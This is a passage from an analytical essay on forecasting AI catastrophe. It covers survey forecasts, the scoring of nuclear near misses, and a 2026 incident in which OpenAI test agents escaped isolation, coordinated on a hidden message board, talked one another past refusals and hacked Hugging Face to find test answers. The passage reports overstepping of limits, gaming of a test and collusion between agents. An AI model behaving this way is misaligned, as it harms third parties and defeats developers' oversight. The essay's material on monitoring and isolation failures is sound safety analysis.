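| Event and deadline | Superforecasters: probability | Relative risk | VOI | Experts: probability | Relative risk | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment, 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
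| Deceptive AI, 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Power-seeking behaviour, 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| Unintended deaths with an ineffectual response, 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| No aligned AGI, 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

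"Unintended deaths" means that AI kills more than a million people within a year without any human in charge intending it, and that experts judge that the world's response barely reduced the chance of a repeat. The power-seeking event happens if developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it does something such as hacking or taking control of a bank account. Some incidents in 2026 already resemble this.

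The two groups' relative risks are hard to compare because the groups start from such different estimates of the risk. For administrative disempowerment, the experts' relative risk of 1.9 would raise a 16.8% risk to about 32%, an increase of 15 percentage points. The superforecasters' relative risk is much higher, at 13.4, but it would raise a 0.25% risk to only 3.4%.

Even 3.4% is too high for the superforecasters. Relative risk can't exceed 1/P(c), so an event with a 16% probability can't have a relative risk above about 6, and no consistent forecaster could hold both of the group's averages. The contradiction comes from averaging very different answers. The superforecaster in the worked example contributed a relative risk of 100, while the other seven gave the event an average probability of 18% and an average relative risk of about 1. Three of those seven would not have changed their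 estimates, and one would have become less worried.

If those seven estimates had stayed the same, the one forecaster's jump from 0.1% to 10% would have raised the group's average from 0.25% to about 1.5%. That is about 6 times the original risk, less than half the published multiple of 13.4.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most sharply about how the risk would change if aligned AGI did not exist by 2070. To count, a system must do well on tests of general knowledge and programming, and safety researchers must be confident that it is aligned. Experts thought the absence of such a system would raise the risk, and this was the most informative question they answered. Superforecasters thought its absence would lower the risk slightly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have thought a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all. Forecasters can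 therefore disagree about whether an event raises or lowers the risk because they expect different things to accompany it.

Experts also expected to learn much more from questions with later deadlines. Their average score was 0.63% of the maximum for questions with a 2030 deadline and 5.9% for those with deadlines between 2040 and 2070. This difference remained when the researchers removed any single question or respondent. The superforecasters' average score was almost the same for early and late deadlines.

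Of the questions in the table, the one on deceptive AI comes closest to the loss of monitoring. It resolves as "yes" if, for example, an official inquiry finds that a leading company's system may have deceived its developers, or the company reports such behaviour itself. Experts thought a "yes" was likely and would barely change their estimates. However, the question can only resolve as "yes" if somebody catches the deception, so it would resolve as "no" if monitoring failed completely. A forecaster who took that "no" at face value would become less worried even though the danger was still there, but hidden.

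### Would a warning shot make things worse?

The experts' answer on administrative disempowerment puzzled a reader of FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted that such an event would be evidence of more dangerous AI, but thought it might also frighten governments and companies into taking the risk seriously. He asked why experts were so confident that the first effect would be larger.

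The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered each question, so any single number is weak evidence. It also suggested that the kind of warning shot matters, and that experts may think this kind would not provoke a useful response or would be hard to recover from. When the institute asked another group of concerned people about events that killed many people or caused great damage, that group expected the risk to fall, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

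The puzzle is harder to solve because the final question doesn't mention society's response. Experts who imagined a weak response, as the original interviewee did, should have become more worried than those who imagined a strong one, but the survey averaged their answers together. The question about unintended deaths, however, specifies a weak response, which leaves little hope that the disaster would do some good. This may help explain why that question produced such a large relative risk.

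### Several events at once

To learn how events combine, McCaslin and colleagues went back to the superforecasters with four of the most informative questions: administrative disempowerment, power-seeking behaviour, unintended deaths, and the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens. The last event happens if, by 2030, enough experts agree that within the next 70 years someone could create a pathogen able to threaten human extinction and that it could be produced for less than $5 million. Each of the four events can happen or not, which gives 16 possible combinations. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred.

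| What happens | Relative risk | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 | 0.94% |
| Pathogens become feasible and the unintended deaths occur | 6.6 | 6.21% |
| All four events | 10.7 | About 10% |
| None of the four | 0.3 | About 0.3% |

The forecasters gave a 2.8% chance to futures that contain both the pathogens and the deaths, but those futures account for 0.18 percentage points of the 0.94% total risk, or nearly a fifth.

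The combined survey also shows why an analyst shouldn't multiply relative risks from a table. The four events had separate relative risks of 13.4, 2.4, 23.2 and 1.9, whose product is about 1,400. Multiplying a starting estimate of 0.94% by that product would give a probability of extinction of over 1,300%. The forecasters' answers for all four events together gave a relative risk of 10.7. The events overlap as evidence, since someone who has already seen AI kill a million people learns less from seeing it hack a bank. The separate figures were also averages of individual relative risks, so one extreme answer can inflate them. For the combinations, the researchers averaged the probabilities before calculating the relative risk.

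If none of these events happened by 2050, superforecasters' estimate of the risk would fall by about 70%.

### How firm the ranking is

McCaslin and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of a method and ask readers not to give the rankings much weight. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in either group between any two questions with similar deadlines. The experts' top-ranked question (no aligned AGI) scored almost 60 times as high as their lowest-ranked one (declining social institutions), but even that gap could easily have been due to chance.

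Each of the superforecasters' two highest scores was due to a single respondent. Administrative disempowerment averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but without the forecaster in the worked example it would have averaged about 0.5%, below the score for deceptive AI. One strong opinion also raised the average for the question about unintended deaths. The researchers kept these answers because, in such a small group, an unusual view may represent a real faction in the wider population. That is a reasonable argument for reporting the view, but not for reporting it as an average. A reader who sees 3.55% will assume that the forecasters generally found the question moderately informative, when one person found it extremely informative and most of the others learned little or nothing from it.

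The same forecaster's answers on administrative disempowerment had been worth only 1.8% of the maximum in the one-minute screening two months earlier, compared with 25% in the main survey, although the wording was identical. Across all the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' scores in the two rounds had almost no correlation. In the screening, every superforecaster's answers gave deep learning revenue no value as an indicator, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Their scores on later questions had a correlation of 0.99 between rounds, although much of that may come from one extreme answer on unintended deaths that appeared both times.

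The starting estimates also changed. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey on combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, and a second forecaster's rose from 1% to 4.2%. Everyone else who answered both surveys kept the same estimate. The second forecaster's new estimate alone would contribute 0.6 percentage points to a seven-person average, so the 0.94% in the survey on combinations mostly represents one person's view. The researchers couldn't tell whether events or thinking through 16 scenarios had changed the two forecasters' minds.

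The screening may also have removed good questions. The people who stood in for the experts predicted poorly which questions the experts would find informative. As a check, the researchers had included a question chosen at random from those that both groups of screeners ranked in the bottom half. The experts ranked this question, about whether AI would buy goods and services on its own, second among the 2030 questions. The two questions closest to the cheap capability gain and the loss of monitoring might therefore have done well if the experts had seen them.

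The study's clearest positive result is that, among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting websites, a statistically significant difference. For later deadlines, the ratio was 11, but it could have been due to chance. The superforecasters learned nothing from the questions about whether AI would make a full-length film or beat a leading grandmaster at chess.

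The interviews seem to have produced better questions, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. Removing the one extreme answer on administrative disempowerment would lower the ratio for 2030 from nine to roughly six. FRI also selected most of its own questions for their scores in the screening, but picked the website questions for their popularity. Website users often choose questions because they are interesting in themselves, and nobody had asked them to find signs of extinction.

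All of these results depend on people being able to make sensible conditional forecasts for events decades away, and there is little evidence on whether they can. Many of the forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, which implied that the event *and* extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. Tversky and Kahneman's analysts made the same mistake about Poland. The survey software prompted the forecasters to revise such answers.

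### Why the two sides disagree

The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had already spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 debating AI with people who were far more worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

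Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the fact that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

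Each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The gap also remained when the researchers asked about a less extreme outcome. The median forecasts were 1% and 32% for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

The participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. The participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more. The table gives median answers for some of the most informative questions and two others of interest here. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

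| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability | Risk with / without it | VOI | Sceptics: probability | Risk with / without it | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1.35% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
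| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 0.43% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Fast gains in AI efficiency | 15% | 32% / 23% | 0.06% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 0% |
| Escalating warning shots (one-hour forecast) | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.22% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 0.01% |

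The best question for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If respected alignment researchers became much less worried by 2030, they would presumably have seen some reassuring evidence, and a forecaster can take that into account without knowing what the evidence will be. But the question doesn't identify that evidence, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which developments to watch.

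The concerned group saw war between major powers as a large risk factor. Based on the group's median answers, its estimate of the risk would fall by about a tenth if it knew there would be no such war by 2030. This is close to Ord's figure for great-power war, but he was estimating how much removing the chance of war would reduce all existential risk over a century. The concerned participants estimated only what they would believe after learning whether a war had happened.

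The question on fast efficiency gains is the closest to one about cheap capability gains. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 32% if such gains happened and 23% if they didn't. Those figures suggest a score of about 0.5% of the maximum, but the group's median score was only 0.06%. The two differ because the median probabilities come from different people, and at least half of the group would learn almost nothing from the answer. Sceptics' estimate of the risk would triple if the gains happened, but they consider the gains so unlikely that the question has practically no value for them.

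Some widely discussed developments had no value for the median person in either group, including American economic growth averaging 4% a year, a legal requirement to test AI systems before deployment, and AI that writes successful apps and academic reviews on its own. A few of these questions probably had no value because of their wording. For example, participants in both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but the question's requirement of four peer-reviewed demonstrations seemed too easy to meet.

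In the ten-minute round of the warning-shot question, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk rose to 37% when they supposed a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents had occurred. In the longer round, it fell to 17%, the result FRI cited in its forum reply. The extra time may have led people to consider how governments would react, but the researchers had also rewritten the question, so the two effects can't be separated. Rosenberg and colleagues call the same event a "red flag" for sceptics, meaning that it would greatly increase their concern but they consider it very unlikely. It would make the median sceptic about 13 times as worried, but its value of information is only 0.01% of the maximum. A government designing an alarm system would want red flags on its list even if they score close to zero on this measure.

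### How little 2030 would settle

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much two people on opposite sides should expect their disagreement to shrink once they learn the answer to a question. They call this the question's value of discrimination. The question with the highest value was whether the AI evaluator METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

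If evaluators did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would still be 25%. Sceptics had found theoretical arguments for the risk unconvincing and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. If evaluators didn't find such abilities, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured that several more years of progress had not produced the danger.

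The figure is so low partly because a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently believe that she has more than a 10% chance of being above 1% in 2030, since that alone would put her average above 0.1%. She has to expect almost any question to leave her forecast close to where it began. The participants may also have failed to find the best questions, and they may have pictured different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is safe will imagine the mildest incident that meets the criteria, while someone who thinks it is dangerous will imagine something much worse.

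The 5% also applies to one question at a time. The participants didn't estimate the risk after several surprising events, and the four-event survey in *Conditional Trees* suggests that a combination of events could change sceptics' estimates much more than any single answer in the table.

A more basic reason is that the two groups expect the danger at different times. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human wellbeing. But their median estimates of the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2450 for sceptics and 2045 for the concerned.

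On the sceptics' timetable, a quiet decade is weak evidence about the eventual danger, and an alarming one still leaves centuries to respond. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what has often happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No event with a 2030 deadline tests either assumption directly, so the two groups could agree on everything that happens by then and still give the same development very different weights.

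## What do incidents and near misses say about the chance of catastrophe?

Nobody will know for decades whether the forecasters' estimates for 2100 were accurate. Incidents provide evidence sooner, even when they do little damage. An accident precursor is an incident in which some but not all of the barriers against a serious accident failed. Nuclear engineers score such an incident by estimating how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. An analyst can ask the same question about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

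### How the nuclear industry scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor core melted. The NRC uses the programme to estimate the probability of damage to a reactor's core rather than the number of deaths.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. American plants must report certain events, and a national laboratory reviews the reports and screens out about 85% of them. If an event needs detailed study, an analyst starts with a model of that plant, similar to the fault trees described earlier. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the event as failed, leaves the rest with its usual chance of failing, and calculates the probability of core damage. A second analyst checks the result, and if the event counts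 as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

If the event started a dangerous sequence, for example by cutting the plant off from the electricity grid, the score is the probability that the sequence would have ended in core damage. This is P(U|c), with core damage as U. If equipment was out of action but nothing happened that required it, the score is the amount by which the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 with its backup generator and 1 in 10,000 without it. If the generator is broken for 30 days, the score is

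(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 30/365,

or about 7 in a million. A fault that lasts a year scores twelve times as high as one that lasts a month.

The NRC counts a fault of this kind as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page (last updated July 2025). An event that starts a dangerous sequence may have to meet a higher, plant-specific threshold, which screens out routine shutdowns. An "important" precursor scores at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" one at least 1 in 1,000.

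A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in March 1975 has one of the highest scores. An engineer used a candle to check a wall seal for air leaks and set fire to a tray of cables. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, along with the instruments that monitored the core's power. Operators shut the reactor down by hand and kept it cool with pumps that were still running. The NRC estimates that the event had a 40% chance of ending in core damage.

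The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is from 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant. Analysts combined several faults, including a damaged reactor vessel head and a drain that might have clogged in an emergency, and estimated the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000. They count equipment that is off for testing or maintenance as well as broken equipment, because neither can help in an emergency. They also search the plant's other reports for faults that overlapped in time, since two minor faults can be dangerous together.

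### When barriers share a cause

Suppose three barriers stand between an incident and a catastrophe, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 case in 1,000. An incident that gets through two of them leaves only the third, so its chance of becoming a catastrophe is 10%.

Now suppose each barrier still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, so that cause occurs 5% of the time. In the other 95%, each barrier fails independently with a probability of about 5.3%. The first two barriers both fail 5.26% of the time, and all three fail 5.01% of the time, so an incident that gets past the first two barriers has a 95% chance of getting past the third.

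An analyst who doesn't know which description is right can learn from the incident. A double failure is about five times as likely if there is a shared cause, so if she starts by giving each description a 50% chance, she should now be 84% confident that there is one. Her score for the incident is then 82%. The third barrier's good record should not reassure her, because most of it comes from times when the shared cause was absent.

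An incident's score also has to be combined with how often such incidents happen. If incidents with a 1% score happen once a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe from them is 1%. If a capability gain lets ten times as many people run similar agents, and the barriers stay the same, that chance rises to almost 10%. The loss of monitoring would instead raise the score of each incident, and would itself count as a fault even in a month when no agent misbehaved.

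### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents that got stuck on these began looking for the answers elsewhere.

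The agents created a message board inside a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software, and reached the internet through the same service. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold the solutions to the test. They gained control of dozens of its servers and copied some private data. Many of them already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

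OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed the agents' access and made repairs. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

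Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and staff linked the agents to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agents' own restraint | Failed in many agents, while others refused to take part |
| Separation from the internet | Failed |
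| Separation between agents | Failed |
| Instructions and filters used in OpenAI's public products | Off during the test |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Not in use on this test |
| Security alerts and the response to them | Alerts in June and early July didn't lead to a lasting fix, but the alert on 19 July led to a shutdown |
| Hugging Face's defences | Failed to keep the agents out, but the company detected the intrusion |
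| OpenAI's ability to shut the models down | Held |

OpenAI had switched off the filters to measure what the models could do without them. That would not change the score under the NRC's rules. It would matter to anyone using the incident to judge OpenAI's public products, since OpenAI later found that adding its usual product instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

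Several of the barriers failed from shared causes. Treating the test as an internal exercise removed both the product safeguards and the monitoring of reasoning. The agents' separation from the internet and from each other depended on the same software service, which they compromised. The technical report recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

The message board also let agents influence whether others held back. In one case, an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its instructions and paused. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Refusals by other agents gave limited protection because the attack needed only some agents to be willing. If each of 500 independent agents had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so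 would be over 99%.

The agents may also have learned to misbehave from the earlier incidents. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems, and the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the probing. This has no close equivalent in a nuclear plant, where components such as pumps don't learn from earlier failures.

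### What a score would need

The NRC has a fixed outcome, a model of each plant, and decades of data on how often the parts fail, so it can score an event. An analyst of the Hugging Face attack has none of these. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's account contains no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. To cause a catastrophe of, say, a million deaths, similar agents would have to attack something that many lives depend on, escape notice for long enough, and then resist attempts to stop them.

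If those steps had probabilities of 1%, 10% and 10%, the score would be 1 in 10,000, just enough for the NRC to call the event important. If they were 10%, 50% and 50%, the score would be 2.5%, or 25 times the threshold for a significant precursor. The available evidence doesn't rule out either set of numbers.

The incident is most informative about detection. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them, and another company noticed the attack first. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

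The incident provides less evidence about shutdown. OpenAI stopped the test soon after it began investigating and had reportedly shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the agents tried to prevent the shutdown, so the incident doesn't show what would happen if they did.

The least certain step is the first one, the choice of target. AISI observed that other developers' models had mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation in earlier incidents, so a model could attack something dangerous without any wish to cause harm. To estimate how likely this is, an analyst would need to know how often agents reach real systems during tests and what those systems control. Companies would have to report harmless escapes as well as the ones that make the news.

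Outside investigators could help supply such numbers, but they saw only part of this incident. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the missed warnings in May and June or the eventual response.

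### Degrees of loss of control

Another way to grade an incident is by how much harm it did and how hard it was to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales and derived three degrees of loss of control:

| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and below the economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event |
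| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction |

Based on what OpenAI has reported, the Hugging Face attack was a deviation, and so is an AI assistant deleting a customer's files by mistake. Both have the same degree because the scale measures the harm that occurred, while a precursor score measures how much protection was left. The NRC, for example, ranked the 2002 fault at Davis-Besse among the most serious events in its records, even though it did not damage the core.

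This leaves open which deviations are signs of something worse. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the likelihood of any scenario, but part of their argument suggests an answer. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help. In that state, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction would be enough to trigger a loss of control, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger completely.

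On this view, the Hugging Face attack is a more worrying deviation than the deleted files because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. If an assistant misuses permissions it already has, someone should reduce them, but the reduction may not last if an agent can acquire new ones. An analyst would learn more from the number of barriers breached, and whether they failed for the same reason, than from the cost of the damage.

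### Did the attack meet the forecasters' criteria?

Three of the questions written for *Conditional Trees* describe events of this general kind. McCaslin and colleagues published exact criteria for each, so readers can check whether any of these events have already occurred.

| Question | Main criteria | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking behaviour, by 2050 | A developer tries to disable its own AI system, which cost at least $5 million, after the system does something on a list that includes hacking | Almost certainly |
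| Deceptive AI, by 2030 | An inquiry finds that a top company's AI may have deceived its developers, *or* experts conclude that it hid a plan that did at least $10,000 of damage, *or* a top company reports deceptive behaviour by one of its best systems | Probably, but because of earlier test results |
| Warning shots, by 2050 | AI kills at least 200 people or does at least $2 billion of damage by 2040, and something similar happens again at least two years later | No |

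The agents hacked other companies' systems, and OpenAI responded by stopping all use of the research model and locking its parameters away. OpenAI hasn't published the model's cost, but the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very likely exceeded the $5 million threshold. Superforecasters gave the event a 38% chance of happening by 2050, and experts gave it a 54% chance. It seems to have happened in 2026.

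It would be a mistake to apply the survey's relative risks mechanically, which would raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from 0.25% to 0.6% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 24%. The expert who suggested the question had imagined a conflict with an AI system serious enough to force a shutdown. The OpenAI agents' cheating on a test meets the written criteria but is probably milder than what many forecasters had in mind. However, it happened 24 years before the deadline, which should make it more alarming than a later "yes".

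The question on deceptive AI is harder to settle. OpenAI identified four patterns of misbehaviour in the attack: cheating, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. None of these is deception of the developer, although a lenient judge might count the message board as concealment. The third route to a "yes" looks easier, because OpenAI had already reported covert actions by o3 in September 2025. If o3 still counted as one of the company's best systems then, the answer was already "yes" ten months before the attack. The expert who proposed the question had specified deception "at deployment", but the final criteria left that condition out.

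OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", but the damage it has reported is far below the survey's threshold of 200 deaths or $2 billion. The survey's definition would exclude most warnings that do little harm, which are the ones people should most want.

### When a warning lowers the risk

A warning affects an analyst's estimate because it provides evidence about the danger and may lead people to reduce it. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, then raises her estimate to 15% after an incident shows that models are more dangerous than she thought. If companies and governments then take steps that remove a fifth of the risk, her estimate falls to 12%.

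Her estimate has risen from 10% to 12%, but the incident has made people safer. Without it, the models would have been just as dangerous, nobody would have acted, and the risk would have stayed at the 15% that a better-informed analyst would have estimated. An analyst's estimate can therefore rise after a warning even when the warning has reduced the risk.

If what an incident reveals multiplies the estimated chance of catastrophe by k, the response to the incident must remove more than 1 − 1/k of that revised risk to bring the estimate below its starting point. That threshold is a third if k is 1.5, half if k is 2, and nine tenths if k is 10.

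This may help explain why the two sides in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reacted so differently to a series of deadly AI incidents. In the longer round, the incidents lowered the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk by about a quarter but multiplied the median sceptic's by 13. People who already believe that AI is dangerous learn little from seeing it do harm, so the change in their estimates mostly reflects how they expect governments to respond. The two groups could differ this much even if they agreed completely about that response. If both expected it to remove about a quarter of the risk, the figures would imply that the concerned group learned almost nothing from the incidents, while what the sceptics learned multiplied their estimate by about 17.

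Many of the experts interviewed for *Conditional Trees* doubted that the reaction to an incident would be good, and several proposed events that included a weak one. One described warning shots that nobody knew how to deal with and that attracted little political interest. Another imagined companies using AI in ways that did as much damage as a major oil spill, and continuing to do so afterwards. A more hopeful expert suggested a disaster that led the United States, China and other countries to cooperate closely on alignment. McCaslin and colleagues turned that into a question about whether an international body with a budget of at least $20 million would check that its members, including the United States and China, followed AI standards. They left the disaster out of the question, so it measures only the response.

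An incident can also add to the danger directly. The Hugging Face attack showed potential attackers that groups of agents can work together to break into well-defended systems. According to the technical report, criminals and hostile states should be expected to build such groups on purpose. Publishing the lessons helps defenders, but some of the same information is useful to attackers.

### What changed after the attack

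OpenAI's response addressed several of the barriers that had failed. The company says it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also built stronger isolation for its tests and began to require monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation.

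The changes to incident response are the most specific. Automated alerts now go to researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had been rated severe enough, staff would have stopped a test that they allowed to continue.

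These measures were expensive but didn't stop development for long. OpenAI began releasing Astra eight days after publishing its findings. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but by November it had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI's response relies on monitoring, which is a weakness. Its strongest evidence that it could prevent a repeat is that its monitor would have caught these agents, which wrote openly about what they were doing. In some tests, OpenAI's newer models have proved harder to monitor this way, so a monitor that would have worked in July may be less reliable for the models OpenAI now has to supervise. Stronger isolation doesn't have this problem, so it matters a great deal whether isolation and monitoring would fail independently.

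### Should anyone expect warnings to help?

The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging because it shows that an industry can have many serious near misses and then far fewer. The NRC lists 21 significant precursors between 1977 and 1979, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and only the one at Davis-Besse since then. It also reported no "abnormal occurrences", a category that includes significant precursors, at commercial nuclear plants in the 2025 fiscal year. The figures can't show how much of the decline is due to studying precursors, because plants, rules and methods of analysis all changed over the same period.

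The same list also contains warnings that did not prevent later events. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which the NRC scores at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and this time the core was damaged. In 1978, an expert committee had urged the NRC to analyse precursors as they appeared, but the programme began only after the accident. Davis-Besse appears on the list seven times between 1977 and 2002, and three of those events involved its emergency feedwater system, which helps cool the reactor when the normal supply is lost.

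OpenAI's experience in May and June looks more like the second pattern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The people who saw the early activity weren't the leaders responsible for responding to security incidents, and those leaders didn't understand its significance. OpenAI responded seriously only after the agents had attacked another company and the attack was public.

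Competition is another reason for doubt. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and its new safeguards won't cover those models. OpenAI's proposal to hold all leading developers to the same standard would help, but a developer that fears losing its lead may prefer to treat the attack as a problem specific to OpenAI.

Warnings can also lose their force. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, people will "cry wolf" over minor events and become sceptical of the whole idea. A run of incidents that end safely could have a similar effect, since an optimist can take each one as proof that the last barrier works. That inference is reasonable if the barriers fail independently, but the safe endings are much weaker evidence than they seem if a shared cause that hasn't yet occurred could make the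 barriers fail together.

The case that warnings help is strongest where someone has a duty to look for them. American nuclear plants must report even events that did no harm, the regulator scores them, and Congress hears about the worst. AI has the beginnings of such a system. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. A similar duty to report smaller escapes would have covered the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, six weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

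## How reliable are the weights?

An analyst who weights an intermediate development is judging whether it will happen, whether it changes the probability of catastrophe, and by how much. Observers will eventually see whether the development happened, but they can't check the other two judgments directly, because that would require comparing a world with the development to one without it. For example, if developers lose the ability to monitor their models in 2029, nobody will be able to observe how the following decades would have gone if they had kept it.

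Later outcomes will also be weak evidence about which weights are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe after a loss of monitoring at 10%, and another puts it at 2%. If monitoring fails and no catastrophe follows, the odds in favour of the second forecaster improve by a factor of only 98/90, or about 1.09. A catastrophe would shift the odds towards the first forecaster by a factor of five, but if it were extinction, nobody would survive to use that evidence.

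Researchers can test some of the links between an intermediate development and catastrophe. A developer can hide a model's reasoning from its monitor and measure how much more misbehaviour the monitor misses, as OpenAI did in a limited way with Astra. But the development's weight also depends on how often undetected misbehaviour would end in catastrophe, which such a test can't measure.

### The record on whether developments happen

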